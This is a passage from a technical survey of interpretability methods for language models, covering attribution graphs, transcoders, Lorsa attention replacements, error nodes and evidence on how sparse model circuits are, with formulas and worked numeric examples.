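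The method has several drawbacks. With about 100 active features at each position, a single attention score involves 10,000 feature pairs. The method also requires training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, because otherwise the arrows between distant layers could pass through too many combinations of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, an arrow that crosses five layers could take $13^5$, or 371,293, routes, since at each layer it can pass through one of the 12 heads or skip them all. Autoencoders at every layer limit each arrow to one attention step, but the steps through MLPs are then no longer linear, so the scores for those steps may apply only to the prompt under study.

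The pairs also explain the attention score before softmax, not the attention weight. A pair that raises every token's score equally will rank high even though it doesn't change the weights. Researchers can check the scores for competing tokens, but they have to do it by hand. ACC++ avoids this problem, although its channels are harder to interpret than trained features.

### Trained replacements for attention layers

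Both methods explain heads individually, which can mislead under attention superposition, where several heads share one job and each head has several jobs. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested for this in *Progress on Attention*, another Anthropic report, by training features that move between tokens using any combination of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the auxiliary model usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. These features reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't explain those patterns. An attempt to replace whole attention layers with trained ones produced some interpretable heads, but the researchers couldn't solve its training problems.

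He, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a working replacement layer, called Lorsa, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. It has thousands of small heads that each write along a single direction, and only the most active ones contribute at any token. For Llama 3.1 8B, it replaces the 32 heads in a layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at a time. This takes 512 million parameters per layer, eight times as many as the original. About a quarter of the learned heads do work that the original model spreads over several heads.

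Some Lorsa heads have very specific functions. When Llama processes "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. In automatic ratings on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as features from sparse autoencoders, with six wins, three losses and 15 ties.

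He and colleagues train Lorsa to reproduce a layer's output, but the training objective doesn't require it to attend to the same tokens for the same reasons. A Lorsa head may therefore provide a clear explanation that doesn't match how the original layer selected tokens. Many of Lorsa's parameters also end up doing nothing. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that initializing Lorsa with the directions that the original heads use greatly reduces the number of unused parameters and improves the reconstruction.

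By April 2026, anyone could try such graphs online with a tool for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). The tool combines Lorsa with transcoders for the MLPs. For each Lorsa head in a graph, it lists the features, and the pairs of query and key features, that contributed most to the head's attention. These lists show why attention in the replacement layers looked where it did, which graphs with frozen attention can't show. Checking whether the same explanation holds for Qwen itself still requires interventions on Qwen.

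*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) changes the model instead of imitating it. Its premise is that even a perfect method will produce complicated explanations if the model's computation is complicated. Further training makes the model's attention sparse while maintaining its performance, so there are fewer connections to explain. The resulting graphs describe the retrained model, and they explain the original only to the extent that training preserved its reasons for attending where it did.

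## Graphs whose nodes are learned features

Heads and neurons are convenient nodes because they already exist in the network, but knowing that one of them contributed to an answer often explains little. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. An arrow from such a neuron doesn't show which of its concepts mattered on a given prompt. Ge, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) that attention heads have the same problem.

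Sparse autoencoders offer features as an alternative to neurons, but the connections between those features are hard to trace through an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature usually combines a very large number of neurons. The link between a feature before an MLP and a feature after it therefore runs through all those neurons and their nonlinear functions. Researchers can measure the link on one prompt with gradients or patching, but it may differ on the next. For example, patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, without showing whether English surnames would activate it too.

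### Replacing an MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder is a much wider MLP that researchers train to give the same output as the original MLP while using few of its neurons at a time. These neurons are the features. Dunefsky and colleagues write the transcoder as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and train it to minimise

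$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises errors in the output, and the second penalises the features' total activation, which pushes most activations to zero. Ge and colleagues published the same design at about the same time.

Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector $d$, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. At a single token position, an earlier feature $s$ contributes

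$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

to the input of a later feature $t$. If $s$ has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. Only the activation depends on the prompt. Information that travels between positions also passes through attention heads, but direct contributions stay linear as long as the attention weights and normalisation divisors are frozen.

The transcoder's own ReLU causes fewer problems than the original MLP's nonlinearity because it acts inside each node, after all the contributions have been added up. No nonlinear step therefore comes between one feature and the next. Indirect effects can still be nonlinear, because a feature in the middle of a path may switch off.

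Ge and colleagues used this approach to trace a GPT-2 small feature that activates inside square brackets. On text like "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", a feature for the opening bracket supplied 104% of the activation at the first numbers and 314% at the "3". Shares can exceed 100% because a feature for the closing bracket contributes negatively, and the "3" comes after a closing bracket. On average, a single attention head carried 84% of the opening bracket's contribution.

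Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features.

They also hoped that the fixed dot products would describe a model's behaviour on all prompts at once. This works well for some features. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the token embeddings with the largest dot products were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably detects Eastern European surnames. But Ameisen and colleagues later found that many large dot products connect unrelated features. Millions of features share the residual stream, so some of their vectors overlap by accident. Many of even the largest positive dot products joined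 features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Recording the feature activations on a particular prompt filters out these connections, since an inactive feature contributes nothing.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ as the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

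$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active at each token, and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

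When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model at once, the resulting model predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. They excluded easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident, and prompts that it got wrong. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it used prompts from its own tasks, so the figures are not comparable.

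A replacement that often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its activations, and add an error term to each reconstructed MLP output:

$$\varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell .$$

Freezing attention and normalisation as well gives a "local replacement model" that matches the original model exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it.

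The attribution graph of this local model has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from feature $s$, at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, to feature $t$, at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\,\to\,c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} .$$

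The number $w_{s\to t}$ is called a virtual weight because it acts like the weight between two neurons in an ordinary network. The Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a matrix of derivatives that relates the residual stream at one place to the stream at another. The triangle means that the MLP outputs, attention weights and divisors stay fixed. The matrix therefore covers every route from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and the residual stream, but none through another feature.

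As in Dual Path Attribution, one backward pass gives every edge into a target $t$. The pass carries the encoder vector of $t$ back through the frozen network. The dot product of the result with an earlier feature's decoder vector, multiplied by that feature's activation, gives the weight of the edge from that feature to $t$. With 88 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 880 features, so a full graph needs about 880 backward passes. To save computation, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and trace only the most influential features.

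The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value before JumpReLU:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t} .$$

Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives 3 from one feature, −1 from another and 0.5 from an error term. Its pre-activation is 2.5, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 2.5. Comparing this sum with the recorded value is a good way to catch programming mistakes but, as with other frozen sums, it doesn't test the explanation.

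Adding up the inputs also limits what one feature can compute. If each number makes its own fixed contribution, a feature can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. Its pre-activations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if it is active for both of the first two, it must also be active for at least one of the others. This is why the graph of Claude's answer to 36 + 59 contains intermediate features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These lead to features for sums ending in 5, which combine with estimates of the sum's size to give 95.

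### Pruning the graph of an acronym

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for even a short prompt like this can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. This gives a matrix $M$ in which each node's incoming edges add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence matrix adds up the paths of every length:

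$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I .$$

The series ends because the graph has no loops. A node's score is its total influence on the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. By default, the procedure keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together have about 80% of the influence, then the edges that carry about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

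In the example with inputs of 3, −1 and 0.5, the absolute values add up to 4.5, so the shares are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If the feature has a 30% share of the output's input, the largest parent's influence along this path is 0.67 × 0.30 = 0.20. A strong parent of an unimportant node therefore gets a low score, which avoids a problem with the fixed threshold in information flow routes. Opposing parents also stay in the graph, whereas they can cancel out under the proximity score.

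Taking absolute values can overstate a feature's importance. If a feature adds 5 to the output through one path and subtracts 5 through another, its net contribution is zero, but the influence matrix counts both paths in full and can rank the feature among the most important.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In the acronym graph, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and spellings. They form one supernode because all that matters here is that the word starts with D.

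The simplified graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A", and these activate a "say DAG" feature. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. "National" has very little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention, which the graph leaves out.

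Grouping features by hand is subjective, but reading them individually can be misleading too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each feature was active on only some of them, and that larger transcoders had narrower features. This is called feature splitting, and it makes graphs of different prompts hard to compare because the same idea can appear as different nodes.

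### Error nodes

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them. Ge and colleagues call them "uninterpretable leaf nodes". An error node shows that something at a particular layer and position contributed to the answer, but not what it was or where it came from.

Error nodes sometimes hide almost all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for a program that searches for passwords, using scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. The graph contains features related to refusal at the start of Claude's reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how Claude recognised the request as harmful. Large errors are not surprising here, because text like this is rare in the transcoder's training data, but unusual prompts are often the ones people most want explained.

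Two scores measure how much of a graph the errors account for. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that come from tokens and features rather than errors, with influential nodes counting for more. The stricter replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to input tokens. Ameisen and colleagues list both scores for example graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Both transcoders used for these graphs have 10 million features in total.

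| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

With per-layer transcoders, 63% of the influence starts at error nodes, even though they supply only 22% of the inputs to a typical influential node. The first figure is higher because each step back towards the tokens is another chance to reach an error node.

### Shorter paths that the model may not take

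Cross-layer features make these paths shorter. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 edges for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer ones. In their per-layer graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path of length seven consists entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 replace them all.

In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so old information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers write it again. If the chain's features only keep the idea of Copenhagen strong enough to use, it is fair to merge the chain into a single feature that writes to many layers.

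Besides repetition, the per-layer graph shows the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which features for the city and the country reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph omits this process. If the process also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph gets the causal structure wrong, even though its start and end are right.

The sparsity penalty gives training a reason to take such shortcuts. For each feature, it is proportional to

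$$\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert\,a\big),$$

which levels off at one as the feature's output grows. Suppose the quantity in brackets is 3 for a Copenhagen feature, giving a penalty of 0.995. If the feature also writes everything that a Denmark feature would have written, the quantity might rise to 4 and the penalty to 0.999. A separate Denmark feature would add a second penalty of about 0.995, so it is much cheaper for the first feature to do both jobs.

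*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, demonstrates the problem in a small model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the model's chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same behaviour. A LessWrong post on the same work gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits in real language models.

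Shorter paths may also account for most of the difference in replacement scores. If 80% of the input at every node comes from tokens and features, a path of 2.3 steps avoids errors about $0.80^{2.3} = 60\%$ of the time. With 78% and 3.7 steps, this falls to $0.78^{3.7} = 40\%$. These estimates are close to the listed scores of 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths and scores come from different example prompts. A high replacement score is weak evidence that cross-layer transcoders describe the model better, because shortcuts raise the score whether or not the model uses them.

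Per-layer transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism. An example in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a one-layer model that computes absolute values. Two neurons are enough for each number, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but a transcoder can imitate the output with a different mechanism.

### Open tools and other kinds of model

Training takes more compute than any other step in building these graphs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B, with more features and more training data. Researchers can skip this step by using transcoders that others have already trained.

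*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open library that builds attribution graphs from a single prompt and works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Users can also make the graphs on the website Neuronpedia without writing code. According to Neuronpedia, EleutherAI has released a separate library, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its own version and used it to study the greater-than task in GPT-2. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another open library, which also trains cross-layer transcoders.

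Researchers have also applied this approach to models that process or generate images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both images and text. Human experts then pick out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* follows features through image generators and finds that the features' main source shifts from the text part of the network to the image part as the picture forms.

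### Using the model's own neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons often treated the entries of an MLP's output vector as its neurons, although each entry combines the activations of all the actual neurons. Using those activations directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller in tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

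The method freezes attention weights, normalisation divisors and part of each MLP neuron's response, then multiplies each activation by its gradient. Like Dual Path Attribution, it splits credit equally when the model multiplies two quantities. One backward pass scores every neuron. The graph has no error nodes because it uses the model's own neurons rather than a trained substitute.

Arora and colleagues tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement. For "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They replaced the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with its average and measured how much of the difference between the two logits remained. About 200 neurons were enough to keep almost all of it, out of roughly 450,000 at each token position. In a separate test of the connections between the top 1,000 neurons, 10% of the candidate edges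 preserved over 80% of the difference.

This is a small circuit for a narrow question. The two possible answers differ only in grammatical number, and the average activations preserve much of what the sentences have in common. The 200 neurons can therefore explain why the model ranks "have" above "has" without explaining why it predicts a verb.

For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the graph had 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 by hand that had especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including Dallas, Texas and "say Austin". These match groups that Anthropic had found in Claude using transcoder features. The match is weaker evidence than one from an automatic method, because the researchers knew Anthropic's groups when they chose the neurons. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many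 neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than neurons, but their neuron baseline set all weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this left out the simplest comparison, running the same tracing algorithm with neurons in place of features. Until someone does this on the same model and prompts, it is unclear how much the transcoders add.

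### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use parts of the weight matrices as nodes. They write each matrix as a sum of simple components,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where component $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. Training looks for components such that only a few are necessary for any one input. It must be possible to remove the others in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output much. To enforce this, an optimiser searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

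The method divides attention matrices as well as MLPs into components, so a graph can include the components that form queries and keys. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, it found 9,972 components in use, about 205 of which were necessary at a typical token position.

The weight components gave more accurate predictions than transcoders trained in the usual way, for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods on matching objectives, though the transcoders then did worse on objectives they had not been trained for. Weight components also seem to avoid feature splitting. When the number of available components grew eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their available features.

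The edges still come from gradients, so they measure how strongly one component influenced another on a prompt, but not the function that connects them. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that such a graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output. Their method also takes more than a single pass, since selecting the nodes in the published examples took 2,000 or more optimisation steps per prompt.

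In one example, the model continues "The princess lost" with "her" at a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for the smallest set of components that would predict "her" with all the others removed. They found six, in two paths. One path carries information about gender from "princess", and the other encodes that a word like "her" often follows "lost". With only these components, the probability of "her" rose to 89.5%.

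The small graph's apparent completeness depends on removing all other components at once. When an optimiser chose which of them to restore, fully or partly, the probability fell below 0.05%. Bushnaq and colleagues then searched for a graph that would also withstand this test, and found one with 150 components that kept the probability at 44.3%. Many of the extra components presumably suppress other answers, which is unnecessary when the components promoting those answers are missing.

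The larger number isn't definitive either, because the number of nodes in the explanation depends on which changes to the rest of the network it has to hold under. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that a strong enough optimiser can exploit random noise from parts of the network that normally have no effect, so a graph that held under every possible combination of changes would include components that hardly matter.

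## Whether a few parents really dominate

All the recorded graphs described so far leave out most of the contributions. This is safe only if the dominance assumption holds, meaning that a few parents account for nearly all of an activation. People also use "sparse" for a different claim, that a small part of the network is enough to produce the output.

Call the claim about single activations local dominance. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the contributions of an activation's parents, from largest to smallest. Local dominance holds if, for a small number of parents $k$ and a small error $\varepsilon$,

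$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} |c_i| \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{n} |c_i| .$$

The absolute values keep the parents' positive and negative contributions from cancelling in the total. Global dominance, the claim about the output, holds if one can delete all but a small fraction of the connections, rerun the model and get almost the same prediction.

Local dominance doesn't imply global dominance, or the reverse. If every activation has only three important parents and no two activations share one, tracing back ten steps leads to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ activations, so the graph isn't small. An activation can also have a hundred equal parents without affecting global dominance, if the output doesn't depend on that activation. Local dominance also depends on what counts as one parent. If a hundred neurons in an MLP each supply 1% of a vector, they are a hundred weak parents when counted separately, but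 a single parent that supplies the whole vector when the MLP is counted as one.

### How small losses add up

A threshold of 3% removes all hundred of those neurons, so the graph shows an activation with no causes. A mixed case is more misleading because the graph looks normal. Suppose one parent supplies 40% and sixty others supply 1% each. Only the large parent passes the threshold. If the method then rescales the contributions it kept, as information flow routes do for attention, that parent appears to supply the whole activation.

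How much this matters depends on whether the small parents' vectors point in similar directions. Sixty vectors of length 1 that point in unrelated directions have a sum of length about $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$, which is small compared with a large parent's vector of length 40. If all sixty point the same way, their sum has length 60 and is longer than the large parent's vector, even though the individual scores are the same as before.

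Losses also compound along a path. If a graph keeps 80% of the contribution at each of ten steps, it keeps $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the total over ten-step paths. To keep 80% of that total, it would have to keep 97.8% at every step. In a graph with a node after every attention block and every MLP, all paths through a 32-layer model have 64 steps, so keeping 99% at each step leaves 53% of the total.

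Ameisen and colleagues' pruning method avoids this by ranking nodes by their total influence on the output, which sets one budget for the whole graph. But these figures are shares of a sum, and a model that has lost 89% of a sum might still give the same answer, so one has to run the reduced model to find out whether the answer changes.

### How much of the graph the top answer needs

Kervadec and colleagues did this for ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using s-Trace. This method scores each connection by the length of the vector it carries, divided by the total length of all the vectors that enter the same node. The search starts at the final vector and repeatedly adds the available connection with the highest score, until it has $s$ connections. Each time it reaches a new node, the connections into that node become available. Because the search uses a budget instead of a threshold,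 a hundred parents with 1% each can still be added, but only after any available connections with higher scores.

The test used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles, with an average of 40 words. For each passage, Kervadec and colleagues built subgraphs of 26 sizes, set every other connection to zero and reran the model. They measured the error as

$$\frac12 \sum_{v} \big|P(v) - \hat P(v)\big| ,$$

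where $P(v)$ is the full model's probability for token $v$ and $\hat P(v)$ is the subgraph's.

The error was high when subgraphs contained less than 0.01% of the connections, and it fell steeply between 0.01% and 1%. About 0.1% was enough to recover the most likely token, and about 1% recovered the top 40–60% of the probability. Getting beyond 60% took roughly ten times as many connections. Beyond the top 10% of the probability, each equal increase in the share recovered multiplied the number of connections needed by about the same factor.

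These results support global dominance for the top answer but not for the whole distribution. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a subgraph gives them 90%, 5% and 5%. The top token is the same, but the error is 0.30, and the subgraph can't explain why the model gave the second token a probability of 30%. The 40–60% figure is also less demanding than it sounds, because a single token can account for the top 40% of the probability when the model is confident.

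At every size, the subgraphs did better than a random search that always took MLP and residual connections first. Taking those connections first makes the comparison fairer, because a purely random search would pick almost only attention connections.

In Qwen3 14B, about half of the connections in the 0.1% were attention connections, 30% carried the residual stream forward and 20% were MLP outputs. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 1.27 million connections on a 50-token prompt. With the same proportions, 0.1% of the graph would contain one in six of the MLP outputs but only one in 2,000 of the attention connections, so the sparsity is mostly in attention.

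Some of the success with the top token may come from easy predictions. Subgraphs could be smaller when the most likely token was a common word, and the correlation between token frequency and the amount of computation ranged from −0.45 to −0.22 across models. At 0.1%, the small subgraphs for two random passages also shared about half of the heads, MLPs and residual steps that appeared in either one. A graph made largely of components that appear for every prompt is less useful for explaining why the model gave its answer to a particular prompt.

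### Were those connections necessary?

A subgraph that reproduces the output is sufficient, but other subgraphs might do just as well. Kervadec and colleagues therefore also tried deleting the subgraph's connections and keeping the rest. They never deleted residual connections, since that would break the model. Deleting less than 0.01% of the graph did little damage, but beyond that the error quickly became very high. They conclude that the connections are necessary.

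This is weaker evidence than the test of sufficiency. They report no comparison with deleting other connections of the same type and size, and the search selects the connections that carry the longest vectors. If the deleted set includes a sixth of the MLP outputs, we should expect damage. The damage shows that the model depends on something in the set, but not that it depends on each connection.

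Zeroing can put a model into unrealistic states, so Kervadec and colleagues also tried removing attention connections before the softmax, which redistributes the attention among the remaining tokens. They got similar results, but did not try replacing the connections with average values.

### How the ranking changes the answer

Earlier in 2026, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite in *Sparse or Dense?*, that language models' computation is generally dense. They tested 13 models on shorter passages, and the error fell roughly linearly as the subgraphs grew, with no steep drop at the start. In OLMo 2 7B, subgraphs with 30% of the connections recovered at most the top 20% of the probability. With s-Trace, 1% of the connections recovers at least twice as much.

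The two methods rank connections differently, which probably explains most of the gap. The earlier one kept every connection whose vector was longer than a fixed threshold, while s-Trace uses the vector's share of everything that enters the node. Suppose an early layer adds a vector of length 1 to a residual stream of length 2, and a late layer adds one of length 10 to a stream of length 200. A fixed threshold favours the late vector because it is longer, but s-Trace ranks the early vector higher because its share is 33%, compared with 5% for the late one. Since the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, a fixed threshold can discard early steps that everything later depends on.

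Ranking by share may overcorrect. It divides each contribution by everything entering the node, which tends to favour early layers, where the stream is still short. Kervadec and colleagues found that early and early-middle layers supply 80% of the connections in the 0.1% subgraphs, and suggest that these layers provide a rough prediction which later layers refine. Some of this pattern may come from the score.

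A search like this can prove that a small sufficient subgraph exists by finding one, but it can't rule one out, because a better search might find it. The sizes in both papers are therefore upper limits, and the earlier result was never good evidence of dense computation. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledged at the time that a better method might find smaller subgraphs.

### Size as a stand-in for importance

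Although length ignores a vector's direction, it worked better in s-Trace than cosine similarity and a modified version of the proximity score from information flow routes, which both take direction into account. This doesn't show that length is better than the original proximity score, because Kervadec and colleagues replaced that score's cut-off at zero with an upward shift of all the scores. With the shift, a vector of zeros, which contributes nothing, can score higher than a vector that strongly opposes the sum.

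Both scores also measure direction relative to the next sum, but an explanation depends on the effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the output distribution changed. A feature's influence through all paths in the graph predicted the change best, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the output. Activation size predicted it worst. Length is therefore a reasonable way to search millions of connections with little compute, but a poor reason to call one component more important than another when a better measure is available.

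### Small circuits for single questions

Wikipedia passages test general prediction, while *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for the connections behind a model's answer to one exam question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its graph connects whole heads and MLPs, without separate copies for each token position, so Llama 3.2 1B has only 386,713 connections. Percentages of this graph are therefore not comparable with those from s-Trace.

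They score connections with a gradient estimate of patching, using a comparison prompt that keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". Let $L$ be the right option's logit minus the average logit of the wrong ones. If $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model, $q$ the question and $q'$ the comparison prompt, the circuit's score is

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

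If the model's $L$ is 4 on the question and 1 on the comparison prompt, a circuit scores 0.6 whether its $L$ is 2.8 or 5.2. Being more confident than the model therefore doesn't raise a circuit's score.

Circuits with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total, had an average score of about 0.6, which is the basis for saying that they recover about 60% of the model's performance. However, random circuits score 0.1–0.2 on these questions, and a circuit has to account only for what the question adds to the options, not for how the model produces a letter as its answer.

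To find these circuits, Wu and Barez had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question. They scored the connections on all ten versions, built a circuit from each, and kept the one that did best on the original question. Simply taking the highest-scoring connections required 200,000 of them, 51.7% of the total, to reach 0.6. On astronomy questions, that approach needed about 100,000 connections to do better than a random selection.

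Choosing the best of ten circuits by the reported measure inflates the result. If each circuit had a 10% chance of scoring well by luck, the best of ten would score well 65% of the time. Wu and Barez checked for this by taking the best of ten random circuits, whose score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections. Luck alone therefore doesn't explain the 0.6, though it may account for some of it.

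The contrast between 1.3% and 51.7% supports global dominance but weakens the case for single-pass graphs. A small circuit existed, but scoring each connection separately on the prompt itself did not find it. Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and the failure of separate scores to capture how connections work in combination. Both problems could also affect methods that need only one pass.

The circuits also vary with the wording used to find them. For one sentence from the indirect object task, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 connections each: one from the whole dataset, one from the sentence itself and five from other versions of it. Only 66 connections appeared in all seven. Wu and Barez see this as evidence of a shared core, which is plausible, but the other 434 connections in each circuit were missing from at least one of the others.

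Deleting a query circuit brought the score down to about the level of a random circuit. Deleting the circuits from the weaker methods had the same effect, even when those circuits recovered little of the model's performance. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is good.

In Llama 3 8B, the average score on astronomy questions fell to 0.4 with 5,000 connections, only 0.3% of the total. Simple scoring did not reach that level with 300,000 connections.

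### What pruning removes from an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores for an attribution graph of one acronym prompt at four pruning levels. Anything pruned counts as missing in these scores, as do the transcoder's errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

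The first nodes add the most to completeness. Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises it by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04, as one would expect if a few features dominate and many others each add a little. A reader can follow 55 nodes much more easily than 236. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the default by hand to keep graphs readable, and they call it arbitrary.

The default still leaves 30% of the inputs to a typical influential node unexplained. A path of average length (2.3 edges) therefore has roughly a $0.70^{2.3} = 44\%$ chance of staying entirely within the graph. So a feature's absence from a default graph is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

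These graphs are small both because they are pruned and because the transcoder's sparsity penalty had already limited the number of active features. When a few parents dominate such a graph, it is partly because of how researchers chose to describe the model.

### Training for few parents

Few active features don't guarantee few connections between them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse autoencoder on the input to an MLP and another on its output. With 32 features active on each side, one token can have up to 1,024 links through the MLP, and ordinary autoencoders leave this set of links dense. Farnik and colleagues added a penalty on the links themselves,

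$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |J_{ij}| ,$$

where $k$ is the number of active features and $J_{ij}$ is how strongly output feature $i$ responds to a small change in input feature $j$. Training then favours features whose values depend on only a few others.

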